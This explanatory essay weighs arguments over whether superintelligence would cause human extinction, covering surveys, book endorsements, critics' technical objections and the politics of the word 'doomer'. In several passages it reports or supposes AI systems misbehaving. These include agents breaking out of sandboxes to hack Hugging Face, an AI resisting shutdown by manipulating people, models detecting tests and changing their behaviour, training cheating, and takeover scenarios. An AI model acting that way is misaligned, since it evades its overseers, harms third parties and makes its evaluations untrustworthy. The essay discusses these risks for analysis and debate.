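The number of signatures on a statement doesn't show what share of researchers agree with it, partly because there is no obvious total to compare it with. The extinction statement had just over 350 signers at launch, equal to about 2% of the number of researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey (over 18,000). Researchers who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree. Many probably never saw the statement before its release, and others may avoid petitions on principle.

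The survey is direct evidence that many worried researchers did not sign. A few months after the sentence appeared, about 1,000 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 10% or more, almost three times as many people as had signed it at launch. However, most of the researchers invited to take the survey did not respond.

Andrew Trask made a rough estimate of the share of each company's staff who had signed the 2026 statement shortly after launch, by comparing the number of signers with the number of employees on LinkedIn. His figures, which thezvi reproduced, were 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind.

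These shares understate support among researchers if the employee totals include many salespeople, lawyers and other staff who were less likely to sign. They also cover only the first day. The threefold gap between Anthropic and OpenAI could equally reflect differences in opinion or in how energetically colleagues passed the statement around. Almost a quarter of the launch signers stayed anonymous, which suggests that some others agreed with the text but did not want to be on any list.

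Self-selection can also make an opinion look more common than it is, because people who feel strongly are more likely to sign. A survey of a defined group is a better guide, so Sandle's report of a majority for slowing or stopping frontier AI is stronger evidence of the field's views than a long list of names would be. In Field's survey, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people overstate them, which may help explain why a mild warning can attract so many more researchers than a stark one.

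### Praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Endorsements of the book come closest to signatures on the unhedged claim, but most of the technical experts who praised it did not adopt its thesis that superintelligence would kill everyone. Schneier and Joan Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Yale, both take the danger seriously, but their endorsements do not commit them to that thesis. Schneier called the book sober and readable, and wrote that both sceptics and believers need to understand its arguments. Feigenbaum recommended it as a quick and worthwhile read for anyone who wants to take part in the debate about regulating AI.

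Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubted that the current course of AI development would lead to extinction, though he allowed that his doubt might be a failure of imagination. He still thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

Some endorsers came much closer to agreeing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told readers there was a 70% chance they would one day admit that everyone should have listened to Yudkowsky and Soares. Jon Wolfsthal, who also signed the 2025 statement, found the book's case compelling and summarised it as showing that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" annihilate humanity. He specialises in nuclear arms control, so his support is weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

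Publishers ask for endorsements from people likely to be favourable and print the ones that help sell the book, so endorsers are a worse sample than the signers of an open letter. The researchers who rejected the argument in their reviews do not appear on the jacket. Even sympathetic readers tend to soften the title when they restate it, which is more informative than the endorsements. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), Mowshowitz explained "dies" as meaning "probably everyone on the planet literally dies".

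## Technical reasons researchers give for rejecting the unhedged claim

Yann LeCun and Paul Christiano, two of the best-known scientists who reject the claim that superintelligence will kill everyone, agree on little else. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Christiano puts the chance that AIs take control of the world within three years, if development continues at full speed, at "something like a coin flip", according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in such a takeover, but he does not say that everyone would. Their objections are best considered separately, because a good answer to LeCun's may not address Christiano's.

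### From a motive to everyone's death

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised the AI industry for years, agrees with MIRI that superintelligence will arrive eventually, but he doesn't think machines are trying to take over or will be any time soon. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), written after Coxon's resignation, he argues that even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over and nobody could unplug them, someone would still have to explain how this leads to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He has never seen a safety advocate do so with any sophistication. He thinks they know nothing about how wars work, although they are in effect predicting one.

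Marcus had made a similar complaint a year earlier, when he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the Times Literary Supplement. He liked it as a call to take AI risk seriously but found its account of how extinction would happen unconvincing. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he advised, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

Nathan Hamiel, a security researcher, also wants people who predict extinction to explain how it would happen. When they answer that a very powerful AI will "figure it out", he calls this "magic, not technology". In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), he quotes a report by the research organisation RAND. Its analysts could not show in any of their scenarios that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but they could not rule it out either. Hamiel thinks people who fear extinction exaggerate this remaining uncertainty.

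Killing every person is much harder than defeating humanity. A pandemic that killed 99.9% of people would leave about eight million alive, many of them in places that outsiders rarely visit. An AI that already ran the world would have no obvious reason to go looking for them.

In the middle part of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares do describe a scenario in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer's control, but their case doesn't depend on the details. Yudkowsky often compares the situation to playing chess against the best program, where an amateur can be sure of losing without being able to predict the program's moves.

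The chess comparison is a good answer to people who think humans would win, but it doesn't explain why losing would kill them. The most plausible cause in MIRI's argument is the AI's building work. An AI that covered the planet with power stations and factories could make it uninhabitable without hunting for survivors, much as people kill insects when they build a car park. According to Wells, Christiano similarly said that many people might die soon after a takeover if humanity could not maintain a habitable environment.

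Christiano has also said that an AI might avoid being unplugged by recruiting human allies and playing people with conflicting goals against each other, according to a report of his lecture in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). If a government then tried to shut the AI down, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing its powers. Hamiel replies to such scenarios that people can easily manipulate AIs, too. That is true of current systems, but relying on it seems unwise.

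Some safety researchers share Marcus's doubt about the last step. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He doesn't think it is clear that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone while taking over. He expects fewer deaths from a vastly superior AI than from one barely able to take over, because the weaker AI might have to kill people to get what they own. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in a comment on the review that Shlegeris did not confidently expect literally everyone to die. Shlegeris replied that the issue comes up so often that he mentally replaces "AI kills everyone" with "AI takeover".

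Marcus is right that even a successful takeover would not necessarily cause extinction. That would depend on the AI's goals for the planet, which nobody knows. But a takeover without extinction would still mean permanent rule by machines. Hamiel, who ridicules extinction scenarios, says his own p(doom) is above zero if disempowerment counts.

The demand for a detailed plan is less persuasive. RAND's failure to find a certain route to extinction is a reason not to be certain of extinction, but it is weaker evidence that no route exists, because people will probably miss some of the plans that something much cleverer than them could think of.

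### Bad design and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Many safety researchers saw this as a warning. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he considered "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but OpenAI had put them in leaky, "horribly designed" sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments for running software that might cause harm. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) presents his remarks as mainly about Anthropic's chief executive, but includes the same explanation of what went wrong.

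LeCun is surely right that a better sandbox would have helped. But the leak in the sandbox explains only how the agents got out, not why they then broke into another company's computers. If they were just following their instructions, this was the literal obedience that Stuart Russell warns about. They also treated a barrier as something to get past, as MIRI would expect.

LeCun could reply that an AI's objective is part of its design, so engineers can correct both the objective and the sandbox. He has long thought that safety comes from such ordinary engineering. In a 2023 talk (Fortune, 2023), he compared worrying about human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered then, because turbojets did not exist, but engineers eventually made them extremely reliable.

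The comparison is a fair warning against judging a technology before anyone has built it. However, engineers made jet engines reliable partly by running them until they broke and examining the pieces, and an engine does not change how it runs in order to pass a test. Christiano said in the lecture Gibbs describes that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to suit what the evaluator seems to be looking for.

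LeCun also thinks many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which makes "preventable" less reassuring. Christiano has a similar complaint. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he said that intruders with very little skill had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. He thought fixing the companies' security would take at least months, perhaps six to twelve. If one of them built a superintelligence before then, humanity's safety would depend on people whose grasp of cybersecurity LeCun doubts.

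LeCun's objection refutes the claim that superintelligence will kill everyone only if careful engineers can control a system much smarter than they are. The July incident can't show whether they can, because OpenAI's agents were not superintelligent and people survived to study what went wrong.

LeCun is also confident because he thinks large language models are the wrong approach. In January 2026 he said that these models, which underlie all the leading AI systems, would never achieve humanlike intelligence and that a completely different approach was needed (Fortune, 2026). By November, systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, which Constantin lists among the reasons Christiano became more worried. Mathematics is only one kind of thinking, so LeCun could still be right about humanlike intelligence. But a system doesn't need to think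 like a person to be dangerous, and it is now much harder to argue that these methods are too limited to matter.

If LeCun is right about language models, superintelligence may come from the different approach that his company, AMI Labs, is trying to develop. The book's thesis covers only AI built with techniques at all like today's, so it might not apply to such a system. That would be a good reason to reject the book's wording, but it would not make the new system safe.

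### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, think AI could change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, and they call all three "normal" technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use the term to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how people should treat it. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

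Part of their argument is that workplaces will adopt AI slowly. An AI model can improve on an exam in a few weeks, but exam results are a poor guide to how useful it is at work. Companies also have to find a use for it and change how their staff work, and in dangerous settings regulation slows them down further. If this argument is right, society will have years to notice problems and fix them.

*AI as Normal Technology* also distinguishes a system's capability from its power. Suppose an AI becomes better than any engineer at managing an electricity grid. The grid's operator can let it suggest changes but not make them, check its suggestions against the records, and install a switch that restores manual control when the voltage strays too far. The AI is just as capable as before, but it has little power unless the operator grants it more. The paper discusses many such controls, including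 audits, fail-safes, circuit breakers and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. Security engineers have used these methods for decades.

The argument works best against the idea that intelligence automatically brings control over the world, and is weaker against a system that becomes dangerous before anyone outside its developer has adopted it. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still acquire abilities that would leave humans very little chance of competing with or controlling it. Hospitals and banks may take ten years to adopt a new model, but an AI company can use its own model for AI research the day training ends.

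Both sides can cite evidence from 2026. The mathematical results weaken the complaint about exams, since a new theorem is itself useful work. But Patel asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing when METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had found that progress had doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted roughly this kind of gap between what AI can do and what people pay it to do.

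The doubling also bears on one of Hamiel's objections, made in September, that warnings of imminent extinction assume a rapid takeoff in which AI repeatedly improves itself, and that there was no evidence of this yet. Progress would speed up in the early stages of such a takeoff, but it could also speed up for other reasons, such as more money and more chips.

The July hack is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a sandbox is the kind of ordinary control they recommend, and OpenAI apparently built a bad one. They could fairly answer that normal technologies become safer after accidents like this, and that controls don't have to be perfect from the start if the early failures are survivable. MIRI disagrees with them about whether those failures would be survivable.

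Narayanan and Kapoor don't tie their view to any single model. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in the view rose. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they called the new interest "strange" and suggested that people who had changed their minds because of GPT-5 might not have understood the thesis. By the same reasoning, one impressive model wouldn't refute it. But a prediction about the foreseeable future must be able to fail, and theirs would if superintelligence arrived soon and people could not control it. Christiano gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers don't slow down.

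In May 2026, Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* still treated their question as the fundamental one about AI. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* attributes much of their popularity to wishful thinking. This may be true of some readers, but it is not evidence against the argument.

They also have a practical reason to resist the unhedged claim. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their warning that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI will "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting AI to a few trusted organisations, for example, would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient and reduce uncertainty about the risks. That is sensible if the chance of extinction is very small. But because society can't recover from extinction, resilience would be hard to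 defend as the main response if the chance were 10%.

### Distraction from present harms

In 2023, Marcus argued that society should pay attention to real dangers rather than far-fetched extinction scenarios, according to Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. He worried about election disinformation, and about people using AI to manipulate markets while another country got the blame, which he thought could escalate into nuclear war. By September 2026, he believed that constant talk of extinction had worsened the situation by making AI companies richer and more powerful.

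Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a well-known critique of large language models, made a similar case against the 2023 pause letter, arguing that regulators should deal with what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and concentrating power. Tim van Erven's complaint about vague extinction scenarios was also partly about distraction. LeCun worries mainly about how the claim affects people who read it. He told Axios, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), that some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction.

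Even if the extinction claim distracts people from other problems, that is no reason to think it false. If superintelligence would kill everyone, almost any amount of attention to it would be justified. Anyone who objects that the claim is a distraction therefore needs another reason to think that extinction is unlikely, or at least that talking about it does nothing to prevent it.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about other harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI causing catastrophe, about immediate harms such as those that concern Marcus, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whatever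 they read, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the objection, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. They are less relevant to the version most critics probably have in mind, which is that institutions have limited time and money. A parliamentary committee that spends its hearing time on superintelligence has less for biased hiring software, and a foundation faces the same choice with its grants. Hoes and Gilardi tested how members of the public felt and did not study the decisions of politicians or funders. Hoes drew a fairly modest conclusion, published by the University of Zurich, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

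*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), another experiment on the public, showed 1,063 people different messages about AI. Existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, and risks to jobs and children were the most effective. Advocates may therefore be missing an opportunity when they talk about extinction, but the experiment did not test whether this draws attention away from other harms.

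No one seems to have tested experimentally whether extinction warnings distract AI researchers from present harms. The closest evidence is the University College London survey, conducted more than a year after the pause letter and the one-sentence extinction statement, in which few researchers named existential risk as their main worry. If the warnings had distracted them, one would expect more to have named it. But the survey can't show what happened to their funding, or what they would have worked on if nobody had mentioned extinction.

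### The case against certainty

Christiano is harder for MIRI to dismiss than the other critics because he shares most of its fears. In 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect disaster, and Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that this could happen in an abrupt coup, and that no existing plan for alignment was likely to work without many changes. But he thought Yudkowsky's confidence was "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument".

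Several of his reasons concern how much anyone can infer from the evidence:

- **MIRI's own failures.** Few people had worked on alignment, and Christiano thought MIRI would also have failed at most of the problems that established scientific fields solve routinely. Its lack of success was therefore poor evidence that alignment is unworkable.
- **Evolution.** Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than MIRI's analogy with natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. If people had bred humans to be friendly and obedient, he would expect the results to be friendly and obedient at ordinary levels of human ability. He accepts that the breeding might fail at levels far beyond that.
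- **Help from AI.** Christiano expects that AI systems will speed up alignment research before they are capable enough to take over. People would also have to check the AIs' proposals, but in most fields it is much easier to check an idea than to come up with it.

Christiano also challenged Yudkowsky to name predictions on which they would differ. He reasoned that if twenty years of experience had given Yudkowsky good intuitions about AI, those intuitions should help him forecast something before the end of the world. This is a fair test, although a person could be bad at forecasting next year's AI models and still be right about superintelligence.

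Shlegeris complained that Yudkowsky and Soares, in their 2025 book, kept switching between the simple claim in their title and a more qualified one, that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. He was "quite sympathetic" to the qualified claim. He also found the book's explanation of why AI might be misaligned excellent and was happy to recommend it to the public.

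Yudkowsky and Soares need to assume that nothing important will change before superintelligence arrives to get from one to the other. Shlegeris thinks a lot will change. People may have years of experience with AIs that are powerful but not yet superintelligent, and researchers will have seen many of them misbehave with noticeably bad consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares believe such changes won't affect the outcome, but Shlegeris found almost no argument for this in the book. Karl von Wendt, a commenter, replied that if nobody can stop companies from building superintelligence as soon as it is technically possible, the world won't have time to change much.

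Christiano points out that only one hope for alignment has to succeed. Imagine three ways of keeping a superintelligence under control, each with a 30% chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66.$$

To be 95% sure that all three will fail, one would have to give each less than a 2% chance of success, which requires great confidence about research nobody has done yet.

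MIRI's best answer is that the three would not be independent. A company too rushed to do one properly would probably neglect the others too, and an AI that could fool one safety check might be able to fool them all. In the extreme case, they would all succeed or fail together, and the chance of survival would be back to 30%, which still leaves extinction far from certain.

Shlegeris would support a weaker claim. He thinks it is unclear whether humanity will survive, that the reasons for hope are not airtight, and that many of them require every company with a dangerous model to be competent. He also thinks society should demand that AI developers keep the probability of extinction extremely low, and that they are not on course to do so. This position closely resembles MIRI's. The practical difference is that Shlegeris prefers relatively incremental safety measures to the book's proposals,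 because he thinks there will be many chances to reduce the risk before superintelligence arrives.

### What developers can learn before failure becomes fatal

Much of the disagreement between MIRI and these safety researchers is about how much developers can learn by trial and error. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time they run a system that could take over. But he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment before then, and he accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the two claims.

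Christiano thinks that even if AI developers get only one try at aligning a dangerous system, they have plenty of useful ways to practise first. They can create small models that show alignment failures and study them. They can also set standards for understanding a model's internal workings and see how far they fall short. Whether this practice helps depends on how closely the dangerous system resembles the models they practise on.

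Yudkowsky expects deception by AI systems to hide other problems until it is too late. Christiano replies that researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance. If they fail to solve it, he argues, everyone is already in serious trouble, so the other hidden problems hardly matter. If they solve it, they can find the other problems and work on those.

Yudkowsky has written that he doesn't claim any of the difficulties of aligning AI would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries. So he and his critics disagree largely about how much time researchers will have, and about how much the lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones.

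Aaron Scher, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, argued for pessimism in a comment on Shlegeris's review. Scher had read or skimmed almost every AI safety paper published in 2024 and concluded that the field was at the stage of alchemy, with no principled understanding of anything. He described Shlegeris's hope as going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, with AI assistance. After some thought, he considered this only "moderately crazy". Scher may be too harsh about the state of the field, but steady progress could still be too slow.

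In the book's story, Sable's developer suddenly runs it on far more chips and it begins to plot. Shlegeris objected that a real company would probably increase the number gradually, if only for practical reasons. Vaniver, a commenter, gave an example of how gradual increases could still fail. Suppose a company runs a system on 20,000 chips and then on 200,000, and the system would start to misbehave at 40,000. If it can hide its misbehaviour by the time it reaches 200,000, the company will have skipped the range in which anyone could have noticed. Doubling the number each time would be safer, but Vaniver asked how confident anyone could be that doubling was cautious enough.

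The events of 2026 support parts of both arguments. The Hugging Face hack was a serious failure that people survived and could learn from, as Christiano and Shlegeris had expected. Yudkowsky's view of deception looks stronger than it did, because tests are less informative when AIs know they are being tested. Developers could still learn from such tests, but only if they found ways to hide them from the AI.

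Christiano has become much more alarmed but is not certain. According to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, he told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, and that the previous three to six months had been "extremely alarming". He puts the risk of takeover within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions.

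Christiano's hopes for alignment somewhat resemble the plan Scher mocked. Patel reports that Christiano expects better grading of AI behaviour, and fixes for systems that cheat in training, to help with the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AIs will work out the rest while they are rapidly improving themselves.

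That plan needs time, which is one reason Christiano's disagreement with MIRI has narrowed in practice. In 2022 he thought AI would speed up alignment research as well as the development of more dangerous systems, so faster progress would not necessarily be fatal. He now wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. If a rival could steal a company's methods, he argues, the company could not risk slowing down when its own models started to go wrong. He admitted that few people share this view in an interview with Patel, which Constantin describes. He was speaking as a private citizen rather than as a member of OpenAI's board.

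## The word "doomer" as description and as dismissal

"Doomer" is an informal and usually dismissive name for someone who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity, but people also use it for anyone who considers extinction a serious possibility. A critic who calls both Christiano and MIRI "doomers" obscures their disagreement, which is largely about whether disaster is nearly certain or just a substantial chance.

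### From peak oil to AI

Barry Popik, who collects early examples of words, traces the popularity of "doomer" to a 2005 internet forum about peak oil, the point after which world oil production would decline for good. That February, a member sorted the forum's leading posters into optimists, who expected no effects; moderates, who expected to live through serious ones; and doomers, who thought it was "all over for the human race".

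Some members liked the name, and one wrote a post that August called "Being a happy doomer". Another told a member who had adopted the name that anyone who had written a book and hundreds of posts was "a fighter, not a doomer". They disagreed about whether a doomer only expects disaster or has also given up on preventing it.

People increasingly used "doomer" to mean someone who had given up. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew a cartoon "Doomer", a man in his twenties who had stopped trying. The climate scientist Michael Mann later complained that "doomist" writing about the climate led to the same inaction as denial.

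MIRI's "death with dignity" announcement of April 2022 sounded resigned, even if it was a joke. By March 2023, the word "doomer" was familiar enough in arguments about AI that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote a post explaining why he was not as much of a doomer as some people. He put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at about one in three.

After the pause letter made extinction a mainstream subject, the word "doomer" began appearing in headlines. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* used it for critics who claimed that AI would soon kill us, but allowed that they might have reached this view in good faith. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described the reaction to the letter as the start of an "identity-based conflict" between people worried about AI's existing harms and people worried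 about its future ones. In such a conflict, calling someone a "doomer" identifies their side as well as their prediction.

### Doomers, decels, alarmists and safetyists

Critics also call the same people "decels", "alarmists" and "safetyists", but only "doomer" describes how a person expects things to end. "Decel", short for decelerationist, means someone who wants AI development to go more slowly. Supporters of effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, made it a common insult. "Alarmist" means someone who exaggerates a danger, and "safetyist" means someone who gives safety too much weight compared with everything else.

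A programmer who wants a halt because she expects AI to take her job is a decel but not a doomer. Someone who is sure that superintelligence will kill everyone and that no treaty could stop companies from building it is a doomer with little reason to be a decel. "Alarmist" also implies that the fear is excessive, so if AI did kill everyone, the doomers would have been right and it would have been a mistake to call them alarmists.

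### The Pentagon's reply and the attacks on effective altruism

In September 2026, after Coxon resigned, senior researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported his warning. Emil Michael, chief technology officer at the US Defense Department, dismissed it at a conference in Washington. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, Michael said it was easy to get caught up in this sort of "doom loop" and described Coxon's message as a lot of fears brought together in one well-written tweet.

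A doom loop is usually a vicious circle, such as when a failing bank and an indebted government weaken each other. Michael apparently meant that frightened people were making each other more frightened. That may have been true, but it has no bearing on whether the fears were justified. Several of the warnings were also hedged. Hubinger had put the chance at more than 10%, and Hinton had told the BBC that 10% did not seem unreasonable. Michael suggested that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government would reduce the harms, but he would have needed to explain how these could prevent a loss of control.

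Officials also attacked effective altruism that month. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, has described groups linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) also found that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

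Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit wider worry about AI before it leads to legislation. Many people who fear extinction from AI have no connection to effective altruism, so even strong criticism of the movement would not refute their arguments.

Investors and company figures joined in. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, sorted over 10,000 tweets into nine lines of attack, including the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common immediately after the resignation. Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, industry lobbying groups or the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, though others had no known connection to the industry.

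Johnston sympathises with the safety side, and he found the tweets by searching for keywords and picking out accounts that promoted the attacks. His data show that these accounts became more active when AI was a major topic of discussion, but they can't show how common such attacks were across the platform or whether many AI researchers agreed with them.

*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were trying to spread a more positive message about AI. An unnamed entrepreneur who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit". The entrepreneur was a Democratic donor, so the hostility was not confined to Trump's supporters.

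### Treating 10% as near-certainty

Alexander and Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, argued publicly about AI in the autumn of 2026. Neither is an AI researcher, but their exchange is unusually well documented. On 20 September Alexander wrote that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that formal debates are a spectator sport. He denied calling Alexander names but stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", starting with the one in which AI turns our bodies into paperclips.

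Two months later, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opened with a scene from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI releases biological weapons and sends drones to kill the survivors. Pinker calls this a forecast of an "AI doomsday" and notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI causing human extinction between one in five and one in three.

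Pinker reports the figures accurately, but they mean that Alexander thinks AI probably won't wipe us out. He also mentions 2027 as the forecasters' most likely year, although in the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030. A reader could easily conclude that Alexander expects to die within months.

Odds make it easier to see how much the word "doomer" can cover. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and a 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. To get from the first to the second, a person would need evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 81. Getting to 10% from 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, takes a factor of only about 29:

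$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{0.1/0.9} = 81, \qquad \frac{0.1/0.9}{0.0038/0.9962} \approx 29.$$

Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% gives an estimate closer to the sceptical superforecasters' than to MIRI's, but a critic who calls them a doomer groups them with MIRI.

If "doomer" means anyone who sees at least a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, it includes much of the field, so it can't also mean a member of a fringe. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites ESPAI's 2024 results, in which over half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome.

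Pinker's better objection to Alexander's numbers is that they are "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes the phrase and awards him the point. The objection resembles Hinton's remark that such figures are wild guesses, but it applies equally to anyone who is confident that the chance is tiny. Robbins also noticed that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it, although the tone of their letters suggests more disagreement.

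### Temperament and motive in place of evidence

Alexander complained mostly about personal remarks. He accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male, and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. Pinker answered that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

Pinker had sometimes mixed criticism of the argument with criticism of the people making it. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he objected that people worried about AI pile one dubious assumption on another. That is a real argument, and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project made a similar one. But he added that the worried group shared this "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and knowing which community people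 belong to doesn't help anyone check their assumptions.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's writing on the subject "dishonorable" and imagined watching him squirm on a stage. He also answered Pinker's first argument, which was that it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep increasing, and that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. This is a strong answer to anyone who expects AI to stall, but even a very intelligent system might have to wait for slow experiments.

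Officials used cruder language. In February 2026, during a contract dispute, Michael called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with a "God complex" (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). By September, Trump's allies were presenting Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". Curi and Caputo obtained a memo circulating in the White House that accused effective altruism of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare. Amodei says he is not an effective altruist, and a person's views on animal welfare have no bearing on whether anyone can align a superintelligence.

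Some critics with no link to the administration also made the argument personal. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a country that neglects ordinary drone safety and pays "oddball drone bloggers with creative facial hair" to worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones into people. Greenwood's serious complaint is that speculative dangers take money from known ones, but many readers will mainly remember the mockery. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Even if that were true of all the movement's wealthy backers, their motives would not make AI any safer.

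When the evidence for a danger is an insider's guess, readers may reasonably ask what the insider gains by sharing it. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander responds to the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. He points out that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but they could still be wrong.

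Michael's department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic when he spoke of a doom loop. That gave him a motive to belittle a warning from the company's staff, but it doesn't make him wrong either.

### The case for using the word

"Doomer" is a fairly accurate word for Yudkowsky and Soares, and any neutral description of their view is much longer. The word is wrong only in suggesting that they have given up, since MIRI drafts treaties and testifies to parliaments. Others accept the word to a degree, as Alexander did when he said he was less of a doomer than some.

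It can also be reasonable to group people who estimate a 10% chance of extinction with those who estimate 90%. The two estimates look similar to someone who puts the chance at one in a million, and Scher and colleagues themselves argue that 10% is enough to justify a halt. If the argument is about whether to halt, it makes sense to use one name for everyone who supports doing so.

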